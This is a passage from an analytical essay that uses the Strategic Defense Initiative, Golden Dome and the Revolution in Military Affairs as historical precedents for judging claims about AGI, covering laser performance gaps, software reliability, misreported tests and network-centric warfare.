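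The tests supported a much smaller claim. They had produced signs of an X-ray laser, but scientists at Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, found that the instruments had probably made the beam look brighter than it was. Woodruff resigned his post in 1985, and the letters became public two years later.

By then a panel of physicists had examined the X-ray laser in a wider study of beam weapons, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis). The panel accepted that Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser driven by a nuclear explosion, but said nobody had proved it could become a useful weapon. Because air absorbs X-rays, the laser could work only above about 80 kilometers. Its supporters proposed to keep it on the ground or on submarines and have it "pop up" on warning of an attack, but a Soviet missile with a faster-burning engine might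 finish its boost phase before the laser was in position.

Teller had real experimental results, but he described to officials a weapon that was still many unproven steps away. Secrecy made this easier because the people who could have contradicted him in public were not allowed to discuss the tests.

### Required and achieved laser performance

The American Physical Society (APS), the main association of American physicists, had commissioned the study because scientists disagreed widely about Reagan's goal. The study group published its report in April 1987. The group's chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard, who had won a Nobel Prize for work with lasers, and Kumar Patel of AT&T Bell Laboratories. The group was independent of SDI but had ties to weapons research, with other members from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, the Sandia weapons laboratory and West Point.

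Bloembergen and colleagues worked out what each beam would have to do to destroy a missile and compared that with what experimenters had achieved. The table gives their figures and some required values and gaps calculated from them. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

| Beam | Achieved by 1987 | Required | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride chemical laser | More than 200 kilowatts | At least 20 megawatts | At least 2 orders of magnitude |
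| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 500 megawatts | At least 5 |
| Krypton fluoride excimer laser | About 10 kilojoules a pulse | At least 100 megajoules a pulse | At least 4 |
| Free-electron laser, at a wavelength near 1 micrometer | About 1 megawatt peak power | 0.1 to 1 terawatt peak power | 5 to 6 |
| Electron beam guided through a laser-made channel | 95 meters | More than 1,000 kilometers | At least 4 |

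The excimer laser, which produces ultraviolet light from an electrically excited gas, shows how such a gap arises. Its designers wanted to keep it on the ground and bounce the beam off mirrors in space. The physicists assumed that three quarters of the energy would be lost on the way, so the laser had to emit at least 100 megajoules for 25 to arrive. That is 10⁸ joules. The best single module produced about 10 kilojoules, or 10⁴ joules, and

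10⁸ ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁴

which is four orders of magnitude. Put another way, the weapon would need the output of 10,000 of the best existing modules in one clean beam. The study group thought that engineers might build it up from modules in this manner, but one technique for merging beams had to improve a hundredfold or more, and nobody had yet shown that a large number of modules could fire in step.

Destroying many missiles would also require about ten shots a second. At 100 megajoules a shot, the laser would emit a gigawatt of light. These lasers converted only 2 to 7 percent of the energy supplied to them into light, so the weapon would draw between 14 and 50 gigawatts while firing, compared with the roughly one gigawatt that a large nuclear reactor generates.

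Other parts of the system also fell short. Turbulent air smears a laser beam, but engineers can correct the distortion by using many small actuators to adjust the surface of a mirror. Experimenters had done this at low power with fewer than 100 actuators, whereas a weapon would need more than 10,000. Clouds also block the beam, so each laser would have to be built at five widely separated sites. The group calculated that at least one of the five would be usable 99.7 percent of the time, which implies that clouds would close any given site nearly a third of the time.

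The physicists wrote that too little was known to decide whether beam weapons could work, and that even in the best circumstances it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" before anyone could make an informed decision. They were more pessimistic about competing with an opponent. While the United States developed its lasers, the Soviet Union could add decoys, redesign its missiles or prepare to attack the satellites, and these steps might be cheaper and need fewer orders of magnitude of improvement than the lasers did.

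SDI's supporters objected at once. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* accused the panel of ignoring how fast the research was moving, citing a particle accelerator that had performed much better than expected. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos wrote a more optimistic 70-page paper and then argued with the study's chairmen in *Physics Today* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987, *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*). The supporters had a reasonable point, because a gap of four orders of magnitude does not show how quickly engineers will close it, and larger gaps have been closed in electronics.

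The later record supports the physicists. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), puts SDIO's spending on directed energy at about $4.9 billion over nine years. Annual spending peaked at $827 million in fiscal 1988, the year after the study appeared, and fell to $162 million in 1993. At that point SDIO still wanted two more years and $176 million for the space-based chemical laser, the most mature of the candidates, and the Army had taken over the free-electron laser but given it no money for 1994 (GAO). A lack of funding from Congress is unlikely to explain gaps of a hundredfold or more, since the program received $800 million, or about 14 percent, less over nine years than its managers had planned to spend in six.

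### Software for a war that nobody could rehearse

Even perfect lasers would have needed battle-management software to detect launches, track thousands of objects, separate warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target and check whether each shot had hit. Planners expected the software to need about ten million lines of code. The Fletcher panel's specialists warned that it would be harder to write and test than any existing software.

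In 1985 SDIO recruited David Parnas, a leading software engineer, to a panel on this problem. Parnas had long consulted for the US Navy and did not object to military research in general. He resigned within weeks and published his reasons in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

His argument starts from a difference between software and most other engineering. A bridge responds smoothly to load, so an engineer who tests it at 10 tons and 20 tons can be fairly confident about 15. But a program can handle a million inputs correctly and fail on the next because of a single wrong character, and a large program has too many possible states for anyone to test more than a tiny fraction of them. Programmers therefore come to trust important software mainly through use, as people run it under real conditions and correct the errors they find, often for years.

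Missile-defense software could not go through that process. Its programmers would have to guess what Soviet missiles, decoys and tactics would be like in an attack. Nobody could stage a nuclear attack to test the software, and a real battle would last perhaps half an hour, too short to find and fix an error.

A tester needs 29 successes in a row to say with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than one time in ten, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. A defense against a full Soviet attack could not be tested realistically even once. Simulations could reveal many errors, but only for attacks that the programmers had thought to simulate.

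Parnas also doubted that new methods would solve the problem. Mathematical proofs can show that a program meets its specification, but they don't help if nobody knows the right specification. He had even less faith in the artificial intelligence of the day, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was promoting in the same years. AI programmers built up rules by trial and error, and he thought this made their software especially hard to predict. He concluded that the system might work, but nobody could ever know beforehand that it would. Without that assurance, the United States would have to keep its nuclear missiles, and the shield would not have made them obsolete.

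The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport group, reported in December 1985 and agreed with some of his criticism. Contractors had designed the weapons first and treated the software as something to add later, and the group considered their centralized designs too complex to work. But the group thought a looser architecture would make the software feasible. If battle stations made most decisions locally and exchanged little information, a failure in one would not bring down the others, and engineers could test a few stations and infer how hundreds would behave.

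This reply answers part of the objection, since breaking a large program into loosely connected parts is good engineering and makes each part easier to test. But each station would still have to handle decoys that its programmers had never seen, and stations running copies of the same program would make the same mistake at the same moment. A looser design limits the damage from broken hardware much better than the damage from a wrong assumption. Stations that share little data may also be worse at distinguishing warheads from decoys.

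Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body on science, to examine the dispute. In *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), the office judged that there was a significant chance that the system would fail catastrophically the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a real war. It defined "significant" as high enough to take seriously but gave no number. This judgment was closer to Parnas's position than to Eastport's, although the office didn't claim that the software was certain to fail.

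### The disputed test of 1984

SDI's best-known success was the Homing Overlay Experiment, which used no lasers. The Army tried to destroy a dummy warhead by steering an interceptor into it above the atmosphere, a technique known as hit-to-kill. The Army had started the project before Reagan's speech. The first three attempts missed, and the fourth hit in June 1984.

In August 1993, former Reagan administration officials told a newspaper that the military had planned the deception with Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's approval, and scientists on the project said the fourth test had been rigged to maintain funding from Congress (Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*). Weinberger would neither confirm nor deny that he had approved the deception.

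The GAO found the accusation partly true. Its *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirms that there was a plan to make near misses look like hits, in order to mislead the Soviet Union and influence arms talks. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their outcomes, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Investigators concluded that the hit in the fourth test was real. They found that the interceptor had located the target with its own infrared sensor, without help from a homing beacon, and that the collision, not a hidden explosive, had destroyed the target.

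The GAO also found that the Army had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see. It considered this reasonable, given how uncertain the sensor's performance was, but the Pentagon had not told Congress about the change or the deception plan. The test therefore proved that one interceptor could hit one cooperative target, but provided little evidence that it could hit a warhead that an enemy had cooled, disguised or surrounded with decoys.

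Later reports from the program were also too favorable. In 1992 auditors checked seven SDI flight tests, five of which SDIO had called successes, and found that SDIO had inaccurately described some results of four of them (GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative*). The Army claimed that one test had shown that a protective shroud over an interceptor's sensor worked, but the test had not shown this. The Army did correctly report that the next interceptor in the series exploded at ignition. The errors were in claims about specific parts, which outsiders without the test data were least able to check.

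### The cost, the outcome and the defenders' reply

The program's goal narrowed as work on the lasers fell behind. By 1987 the Reagan administration wanted to start with kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it, and continue developing lasers for later use. A 1987 press clipping in the Reagan Library (2025) reports a plan for 7,000 to 10,000 orbiting interceptors, which officials assumed would destroy most of the Soviet Union's two largest types of land-based missile. Officials hoped to make a decision in time to begin deployment in the early or mid-1990s. By 1991, with the Cold War ending, the first Bush administration had reduced the goal to stopping a limited strike of up to about 200 warheads.

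In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced the "end of the Star Wars era". He renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to defenses against shorter-range missiles. Brilliant Pebbles, the program to put small interceptors in orbit, returned to basic technology research with much less money. By then SDI had cost more than $30 billion, according to GAO (1993), and had not deployed any defensive weapons.

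A historians' note to Reagan (1983), *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security*, gives a higher figure of more than $60 billion, but that figure covers spending up to the end of the century, including the successor programs.

One reply from SDI's defenders is that its research proved useful later. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), the Pentagon hired three companies in 1990 to develop kill vehicles, the parts of interceptors that home in on warheads in space, and that work contributed to the national missile defense program of the late 1990s. The United States began to deploy interceptors of this type in 2004. SDI deserves credit for this, and it fits the pattern of delayed and partial success. But research on hit-to-kill interception, which destroys a warhead by colliding with it, began before SDI, and the resulting interceptors were meant to stop only a few North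 Korean missiles.

The other reply is that SDI had political effects. According to the historians' note, it drew many Americans away from the movement to freeze nuclear arsenals and dominated arms talks throughout the 1980s. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Some of Reagan's admirers also credit the program with helping to end the Cold War. Historians still dispute this, and the Soviet Union had many other troubles at the time. If the claim is true, SDI worked because Soviet leaders feared it, and their fear isn't evidence that the shield was feasible.

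### Golden Dome

President Trump revived the ambition in January 2025, when he ordered a defense against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. In May 2025 he said the system, named Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and take three years (SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*). Reagan's goal was narrower, and he had allowed until the end of the century to reach it.

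Independent estimates are far higher. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) calculated in May 2026 that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in space accounting for 60 percent. Defense One (2026) reported that the cost would fall to $448 billion without them. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, estimated that his version would cost $185 billion over ten years. He says outsiders get their high estimates by multiplying the cost of old systems (NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026)).

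These figures partly measure different things. The CBO's estimate covers the system that Trump ordered and spans twice as many years as Guetlein's, which covers a plan that the Pentagon had mostly kept secret. The Pentagon could have narrowed the disagreement but refused the CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

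The space-based interceptors are so expensive because most of the fleet is out of reach when a missile goes up. A satellite in low orbit is over any one launch site for only a few minutes at a time. The CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors that could engage only ten targets at once, or 780 for each target (TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*). Planners in 1987 had hoped that a fleet of about the same size would destroy most of the main Soviet missiles, although the two designs differ too much for an exact comparison. The CBO added that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system, Breaking Defense reported.

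Existing US interceptors are a better guide to performance than any plan. The United States keeps 44 of them in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles, and they have hit their targets in somewhat more than half of their intercept tests since 1999. If each has a 55 percent chance of hitting and misses are independent, four interceptors fired at one warhead would stop it about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.45⁴). At four per warhead, the whole force could engage eleven warheads. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles with several warheads each. It adds that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over seven decades without demonstrating that it can stop even one warhead under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

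In September 2026 Guetlein described a smaller first step. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect and improve existing systems to protect against an attack by a country such as North Korea or a surprise strike on American leaders. Trump's three-year deadline now applies only to this much more limited defense. Directed-energy weapons, also postponed under SDI, would follow by 2035, along with other technology that isn't ready yet.

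The Pentagon is at least testing the space-based interceptors before it commits to them. It hired 12 companies to compete for up to $3.2 billion in prizes as they pass four milestones. Flight tests are due to start in 2027, and Guetlein has said he will not put the interceptors into production if they are unaffordable. In August 2026 he announced that all 12 companies had passed ground tests at the first milestone. Three months later Bloomberg reported that officials had dropped five of them, including SpaceX, from parts of the competition because they had not performed well enough at that milestone (Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). SpaceX remained in the running to build hardware.

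Funding may determine Golden Dome's fate before testing does. Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April 2026, and Trump asked for another $18 billion for 2027 through a bill that needed only Republican votes (El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*). In September the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, indicated that this money was unlikely to come. Guetlein had warned a month earlier that the effort would probably end without added funding (Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*). By December Democrats, who were about to take control of Congress, were questioning the program's cost and whether it was needed (Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*). Golden Dome has not failed, but after nearly two years its first stage covers only a small part of what Trump ordered.

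### What kind of failure SDI was

SDI's beam weapons never came close to the power they needed. Its interceptors could eventually hit an object in space, but nobody found a way to do this reliably and cheaply against hundreds of warheads hidden among decoys. In 1985, Nitze had set the standard that a defense was worth building only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than the extra missiles needed to defeat it. SDI never met that standard, which is hard for any defense to meet because the attacker chooses countermeasures after seeing the defense.

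Physicists and software engineers outside the program saw these problems early. Parnas published his essays two years after Reagan's speech, and the APS study appeared two years after that, while spending on directed energy was still rising. These critics worked out what the published goal required of a laser or a computer program and compared that with what anyone had demonstrated, so they didn't need to predict Soviet politics or the federal budget. Lin's account of overoptimism helps explain why officials continued anyway.

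The physicists could say that a laser pulse was 10,000 times too weak because the mission fixed the energy it needed. Nobody has agreed on a corresponding requirement for AGI, and whether AI benchmarks can supply one is a separate question. Unless a doubter can make a similar comparison, SDI is a poor precedent for doubting that AGI will arrive soon. SDI bears more directly on the claim that AGI would let its owner disarm or shut out a nuclear rival. Parnas doubted the shield because its first realistic test would be the war itself, and Fearon doubts the claim about AGI for much the same reason.

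## The Revolution in Military Affairs and network-centric warfare

Most of the technology behind the RMA worked, unlike SDI's beam weapons. By 1991, American aircraft could put a laser-guided bomb through the roof of a chosen building. But the RMA's advocates were wrong about how wars would go, even though they were right about much of the equipment. This makes the RMA a better precedent than SDI for doubts about AGI's military effects.

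### Soviet theory and an American assessment

Soviet officers described the revolution before Americans did. In the 1970s the United States worked on Assault Breaker, a project to use airborne radar to find Soviet tank columns far behind the front and missiles that released guided submunitions to destroy them. Soviet theorists used the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" for this kind of system, in which computers pass targets from distant sensors to long-range guided weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine credits Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, with inventing the term "revolution in military affairs" in 1982. Two years later Ogarkov wrote that such weapons could make conventional forces at least ten times as destructive and nearly as effective as weapons of mass destruction (quoted in Watts, *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, 2011).

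Andrew Marshall followed these writings closely. He directed the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compares American forces with those of rivals. Marshall recalled that his office noticed how much the American projects worried Soviet officers and concluded that investing more would be useful because it would worry them further. In 1991 he asked Andrew Krepinevich, then an Army lieutenant colonel, to judge whether the Soviet theorists were right.

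Krepinevich circulated his answer in July 1992, and a think tank later published it with Marshall's recollections (Krepinevich 2002, in *The Military-Technical Revolution*). By his definition, such a revolution needs new technology, military systems that use it, new ways of operating and new organizations. Together these must fundamentally change the character of military operations and make forces dramatically more effective. For example, France and Germany both had tanks in 1940, but Germany had reorganized its army to exploit them.

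Krepinevich concluded that a new revolution had probably begun and might take another one or two decades. It could make forces ten or more times as capable as similar forces of the previous 10 to 20 years. But he was cautious about the Gulf War. The United States had needed nearly six months to integrate its systems and still used only a fraction of their potential. The Iraqis had neglected simple countermeasures, and he expected future opponents to use decoys, tunnels and mobility, or to seek nuclear weapons. He compared the war to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where British tanks broke through the German lines but could not hold the ground they gained.

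Marshall and Krepinevich soon replaced "military-technical revolution" with RMA because too many readers thought the revolution was only about technology, but the new name didn't help much. In *The AI "Revolution in Military Affairs"*, Daniels (2022) argues that the Gulf War led people outside Marshall's office to treat precision strike as "the" RMA, when it was meant to be one in a historical series. Many also came to expect technology to remove much of the "fog" and "friction" of war, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's terms for uncertainty and for everything that goes wrong.

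### How the claims grew

Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the boldest official case for the RMA. In *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems*, Owens (1996) foresaw sensors that would watch a battlefield continuously in all weather, computers that would turn their data into "dominant battle space knowledge", including knowledge of the enemy's plans, and precision weapons that would act on it. He called the RMA inevitable and thought the United States could complete it perhaps decades before any other country.

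Some critics said the system would work only in open desert against an inept enemy. Owens replied that it would still detect more in a city or jungle than existing forces could. That is a good reason to buy better sensors, but it does not support his hope that a smaller force could pierce an opponent's jugular vein "on the first throw".

Later in 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Vision 2010* predicted a tenfold improvement in lethality and a battlefield that would be "considerably more transparent" to American commanders. The chiefs wrote that by 2010 the United States should be able to achieve "massed effects" without relying on massed forces, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Their *Joint Vision 2020*, published in 2000, set the goal of "full spectrum dominance", the ability to defeat any adversary and control any situation across the full range of military operations, including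 peacekeeping and disaster relief.

*Joint Vision 2010* (1996) also admitted that technology promised less in cities and jungles, and *Joint Vision 2020* (2000) warned that information systems add fog and friction of their own. Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army officer, was president of the Quincy Institute when he wrote *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020* for The American Conservative. He accuses the 2000 document of counting on information technology to abolish uncertainty, which it expressly said the technology would not do. He is more persuasive when he complains that it promised victory in every form of conflict while neglecting history, politics and culture.

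Others had doubts at the time. The British historian Michael Howard told an Army War College conference in 1994 that industrial technology had transformed the conduct of war, but he asked whether war still came down to close combat (Howard and Guilmartin, *Two Historians in Technology and War*, 1994). He warned that well-led armies from poorer societies could still prevail, as Vietnam and Somalia suggested. A Marine officer writing for the Marine Corps Association complained of "extraordinary claims" that technology would let commanders see and understand everything.

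By the time Donald Rumsfeld became defense secretary in 2001, officials preferred the word "transformation" (Lexington Institute's *The Challenge and Promise of Network-Centric Warfare*). Rumsfeld set up an Office of Force Transformation and chose Arthur Cebrowski, a retired vice admiral, to run it.

### Network-centric warfare

Cebrowski was known for an article he and John Garstka, a technical adviser to the Joint Staff, had published in the US Naval Institute's magazine in January 1998. They argued that the Navy should treat ships and aircraft as nodes in one network instead of as separate platforms.

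In their account, a network gives every unit the same current picture of the battle ("shared awareness"). Commanders with this picture can decide and act sooner than the enemy ("speed of command"). Units that know the commander's intent can also coordinate directly with one another without waiting for orders ("self-synchronization"). *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* describes the same sequence and emphasizes that network-centric warfare is about human and organizational behavior, not narrowly about technology.

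Cebrowski and Garstka expected a networked force to strike so quickly and in so many places that it would close off the enemy's options one after another, until nothing the enemy could do would matter. They called this "lock-out". They also reasoned that destroying half of something important to the enemy at the outset also destroys his strategy, and that this stops wars.

Lock-out was a business term for cases such as VHS videotape, which drove the rival Betamax format out of the market once enough customers and film distributors had committed to VHS. Cebrowski and Garstka also admired Wal-Mart, which recorded each sale at the checkout and shared the data with suppliers so they could restock the shelves without waiting for an order. The comparison was already popular at the Pentagon. Munro (1997), in *Just-in-Time Warfare*, reported that a top defense official wanted to use networks to supply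 American forces as Wal-Mart supplied its stores.

In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Hammes, a Marine colonel, attacked this analogy between business and war. He argued that an enemy tries to avoid detection, while Wal-Mart's customers do not hide from the checkout scanner. A company that has lost its market usually switches to another product, but an enemy who has lost his tanks may keep fighting with rifles and homemade bombs.

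The article offered some military evidence. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, an American admiral used e-mail and video conferences to cut planning times from days to hours. This showed that networks could speed up a headquarters' planning, but the crisis ended without a battle.

### From connections to combat power

Cebrowski and Garstka cited Metcalfe's law to explain why networks should be so powerful. Under this law, the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its nodes. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet standard for linking computers, had used the idea to explain why a larger network was worth buying. Alberts, Garstka and Stein later devoted an appendix to the law in their book *Network Centric Warfare*.

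The law starts with a count. Each of n units can connect to n − 1 others, and each connection joins two units, so

number of connections = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten ships have 45 possible connections and twenty ships have 190. Doubling the fleet therefore multiplies the connections by 4.2.

The arithmetic is correct, but value grows in proportion to the number of connections only if every connection is equally useful. A submarine would have to gain as much from a link to a supply truck as from a link to an aircraft hunting the same target. In 2006 the network researchers Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly argued that most connections in a large network are worth little, and proposed that value grows with n × log(n) instead. By their rule, going from ten ships to twenty multiplies the value by 2.6.

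Neither rule measures combat power; Cebrowski and Garstka assumed the connection. Twenty ships with ten missiles each have 200 missiles however well they share data. A crew in a fleet of twenty may receive reports from 19 other ships, instead of nine in a fleet of ten, but it cannot read twice as fast. Shared data can help, for example by letting a ship fire at a target that only another ship's radar can detect. But the size of that benefit depends on the weapons, the crews and the enemy, so only trials or battles can measure it.

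Taken together, the advocates made at least four claims that evidence could count against.

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forces become about ten times as effective | Krepinevich, Joint Chiefs of Staff | Small gains for each weapon or unit |
| Sensors make the battlefield largely transparent | Owens, Joint Chiefs of Staff | Troops keep running into enemies that nobody had located |
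| Networked forces act faster than opponents can respond | Cebrowski and Garstka, Owens | Opponents without such networks keep the initiative |
| Small, fast forces win quickly and end wars | Cebrowski and Garstka | Long wars that need large forces |

### What reviewers found after the Gulf War

Much of the enthusiasm for the RMA came from the 1991 Gulf War, but official reviews later reduced some of the best-known claims about that war. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush told workers who built the Patriot missile that it had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds, the ballistic missiles Iraq was firing at Saudi Arabia and Israel. By April 1992 the Army was claiming success against more than 70 percent of the Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia and more than 40 percent over Israel. Later that year the GAO reported strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements.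 The other 91 percent cannot all be counted as failures, because in most cases nobody had collected the data needed to tell.

In 1997 the same auditors reviewed the air war. The Pentagon and the manufacturer had said that the F-117 stealth aircraft hit its targets with 80 percent of its bombs, but the auditors calculated a rate between 41 and 60 percent. Aircrews had reported destroying about 80 mobile Scud launchers, but a survey commissioned by the Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

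Even the lower hit rate was excellent by the standards of earlier wars, so these reviews did not show that precision weapons had failed. According to Watts, a Pentagon advisory panel estimated in 1993 that guided munitions were 12 to 20 times as effective as unguided ones for each target destroyed. If that is right, precision weapons achieved the promised tenfold gain in destroying targets whose location is known. The Scud hunt was harder because crews had to find the target first, which the sensors and networks were supposed to help with.

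### Biddle's study of 73 Easting

RMA advocates credited technology for the coalition losing so few soldiers on the ground, while others pointed to the incompetence of the Iraqi army. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that neither explanation was enough alone.

His main evidence came from the battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On February 26, 1991, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, each with about 120 soldiers, ran into a much larger force of Iraq's Republican Guard. One of the three, Eagle Troop, destroyed dozens of armored vehicles in less than an hour and lost none of its own. Soon afterward, researchers interviewed the participants and surveyed the battlefield to reconstruct what each vehicle did.

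Biddle and his colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, put this reconstruction into a combat simulation and changed one condition at a time. In some runs they removed American advantages such as thermal sights, which let gunners see through darkness and blowing sand. In others they kept the American technology but corrected Iraqi mistakes. In the actual battle, the Iraqis had piled loose sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in, which marked their positions without stopping tank rounds. They also failed to post lookouts far enough forward to warn the main force.

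American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis avoided these errors, even though the Americans kept all their equipment. Losses also rose when the Iraqis repeated the errors but the Americans lacked their technological advantages. Biddle concluded that technology and the difference in skill had multiplied each other's effects.

Suppose a modern force destroys 90 percent of the vehicles its enemy leaves exposed, and an older force destroys 30 percent. Against an army that exposes 90 percent of its vehicles, the modern force destroys 81 percent of the total and the older force 27 percent. Against an army that hides well and exposes only 20 percent, the figures are 18 percent and 6 percent. Better technology triples the share of vehicles destroyed in both cases, but the gain falls from 54 percentage points to 12.

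One simulated battle in flat desert is not conclusive. The Iraqis had endured weeks of bombing, and the simulation could not easily measure the effect on their morale. But the study explained how the same weapons could produce a rout in one war and a hard fight in another. Biddle later argued more broadly that armies had been surviving heavy firepower by dispersing and using cover since 1918, and that no RMA definition identified a revolution after that date. Watts objects that Biddle could say this only by leaving out nuclear weapons.

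Eagle Troop's commander, H. R. McMaster, became one of the enthusiasts' critics. In *Crack in the Foundation*, McMaster (2003) argued that the Pentagon's plans rested on an unfounded assumption that information technology would allow a very high degree of certainty in war.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the military's Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live troops and involved more than 13,000 people. The command wanted to test its new concepts against a fictional enemy in the Persian Gulf. It chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who distrusted the RMA, to lead the enemy forces.

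Van Riper knew that the Americans could intercept his electronic communications, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. When the American fleet approached, he struck first with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats, some of them on suicide missions. The attack sank 16 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier.

The organizers restored the ships and continued, which was reasonable because thousands of troops still had training to do. But they restricted what Van Riper could do next, including by making him switch on air-defense radars so that American forces could find and destroy them. He gave up command of the enemy force in protest. Joint Forces Command announced that the exercise had validated its main concepts, but later conceded in its own report that the restrictions had left the enemy so little freedom that the ending was scripted.

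Van Riper's attack shows that an enemy could avoid electronic surveillance by not using electronics. It doesn't prove that a real fleet would have sunk, because the result depended on the programmers' assumptions about how well ships defend themselves. The scripted ending is more damaging to the command, because officials said the test supported their ideas even though the opponent was no longer free to win.

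### Afghanistan, Iraq and Lebanon

The first war of Rumsfeld's term seemed to support transformation. In late 2001 a few hundred American special operations troops directed precision bombing in support of Afghan militias, and the Taliban lost power within about two months. But before American forces attacked al-Qaeda fighters in the Shah-i-Kot valley in March 2002, sensors had searched an area less than ten kilometers on a side. Biddle found that the sensors had located fewer than half of the enemy positions before ground troops encountered them.

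In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq with about 175,000 troops in the region, compared with more than 500,000 in 1991. Baghdad fell in three weeks. A new tracking system helped the invasion move quickly by showing units where friendly vehicles were.

The network was much worse at finding the enemy. In early April an American battalion seized an important bridge over the Euphrates southwest of Baghdad, and that night several thousand Iraqi soldiers with tanks counterattacked. The battalion's commander later told *Technology Review* that he had received almost no intelligence about the bridge's defenders. The Americans won without the transparent battlefield that the Joint Chiefs had described, because they had better tanks and crews and the support of aircraft and artillery.

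An insurgency followed the invasion. Nearly 4,500 American service members died in Iraq by the end of 2011, all but about 140 of them after President George W. Bush declared the end of major combat on May 1, 2003. The United States still had around 170,000 troops there in 2007, so massed effects still required massed forces in this war. Cebrowski saw Iraq as evidence for his ideas. In the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, he called recent progress in networking American forces, "evident in Afghanistan, Iraq, and elsewhere", most encouraging. That was a fair claim about the invasion, but his theory had also been about stopping wars.

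Israel had developed its own version of the RMA before it went to war with Hezbollah in Lebanon in July 2006. Its air force destroyed most of Hezbollah's known longer-range rocket launchers on the first night, a success for intelligence and precision weapons. But Hezbollah fired about 4,000 mostly short-range rockets over 34 days, and Israel could not find the launchers fast enough to stop them. Biddle and Jeffrey Friedman interviewed Israeli participants and found that Hezbollah's infantry had fought from well-concealed positions and often held its ground.

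Hezbollah had precision weapons too. On July 14 one of its cruise missiles damaged the Israeli warship *Hanit* ten nautical miles off Beirut, according to Watts. An Israeli commission of inquiry also blamed poor leadership and badly prepared ground forces for the disappointing result, so the war in Lebanon did not test technology alone. But it was evidence against the idea that a country with better networks would keep its opponents from responding.

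### Future Combat Systems

The Army designed armored vehicles that relied on the promise of certainty. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* lists the vehicles' program, Future Combat Systems, among those that network-centric warfare influenced, along with two classes of Navy warship. The Army wanted the vehicles to be light enough to fly in a C-130 transport aircraft, so they could weigh only about 20 tons, compared with roughly 70 for an Abrams tank. They would have much less armor, but the network was meant to find enemies first so that soldiers could destroy them from a distance.

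This design could work only if sensors missed very few enemy positions. If they found 95 percent of 200 positions, a lightly armored brigade would still run into the other ten. In the Shah-i-Kot valley, sensors had found fewer than half of the enemy positions.

Roadside bombs in Iraq showed that insurgents could attack at close range before any sensor detected them. The Army added armor, which made the vehicles too heavy for the original plan. The estimated size of the software also grew, from 34 million lines of code at the start to about 95 million by 2008, according to the GAO. By comparison, planners had expected SDI to need ten million lines.

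Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the vehicles in 2009. He objected that their designers still expected better information to make up for thinner armor, despite what had happened in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army ended the $19 billion program but kept some of the sensors and radios for other units. Plummer adds that the cancellation left a conceptual vacuum that, in some people's view, the Army is still trying to fill.

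### The advocates' reply

Advocates can point out that precision strike became the normal American way of fighting. Watts, who worked for Marshall and later for Krepinevich's think tank, reports that 92 percent of the more than 230,000 munitions used in the 1991 air campaign were unguided. In 2003 the United States used fewer than 28,000, and about 65 percent were guided.

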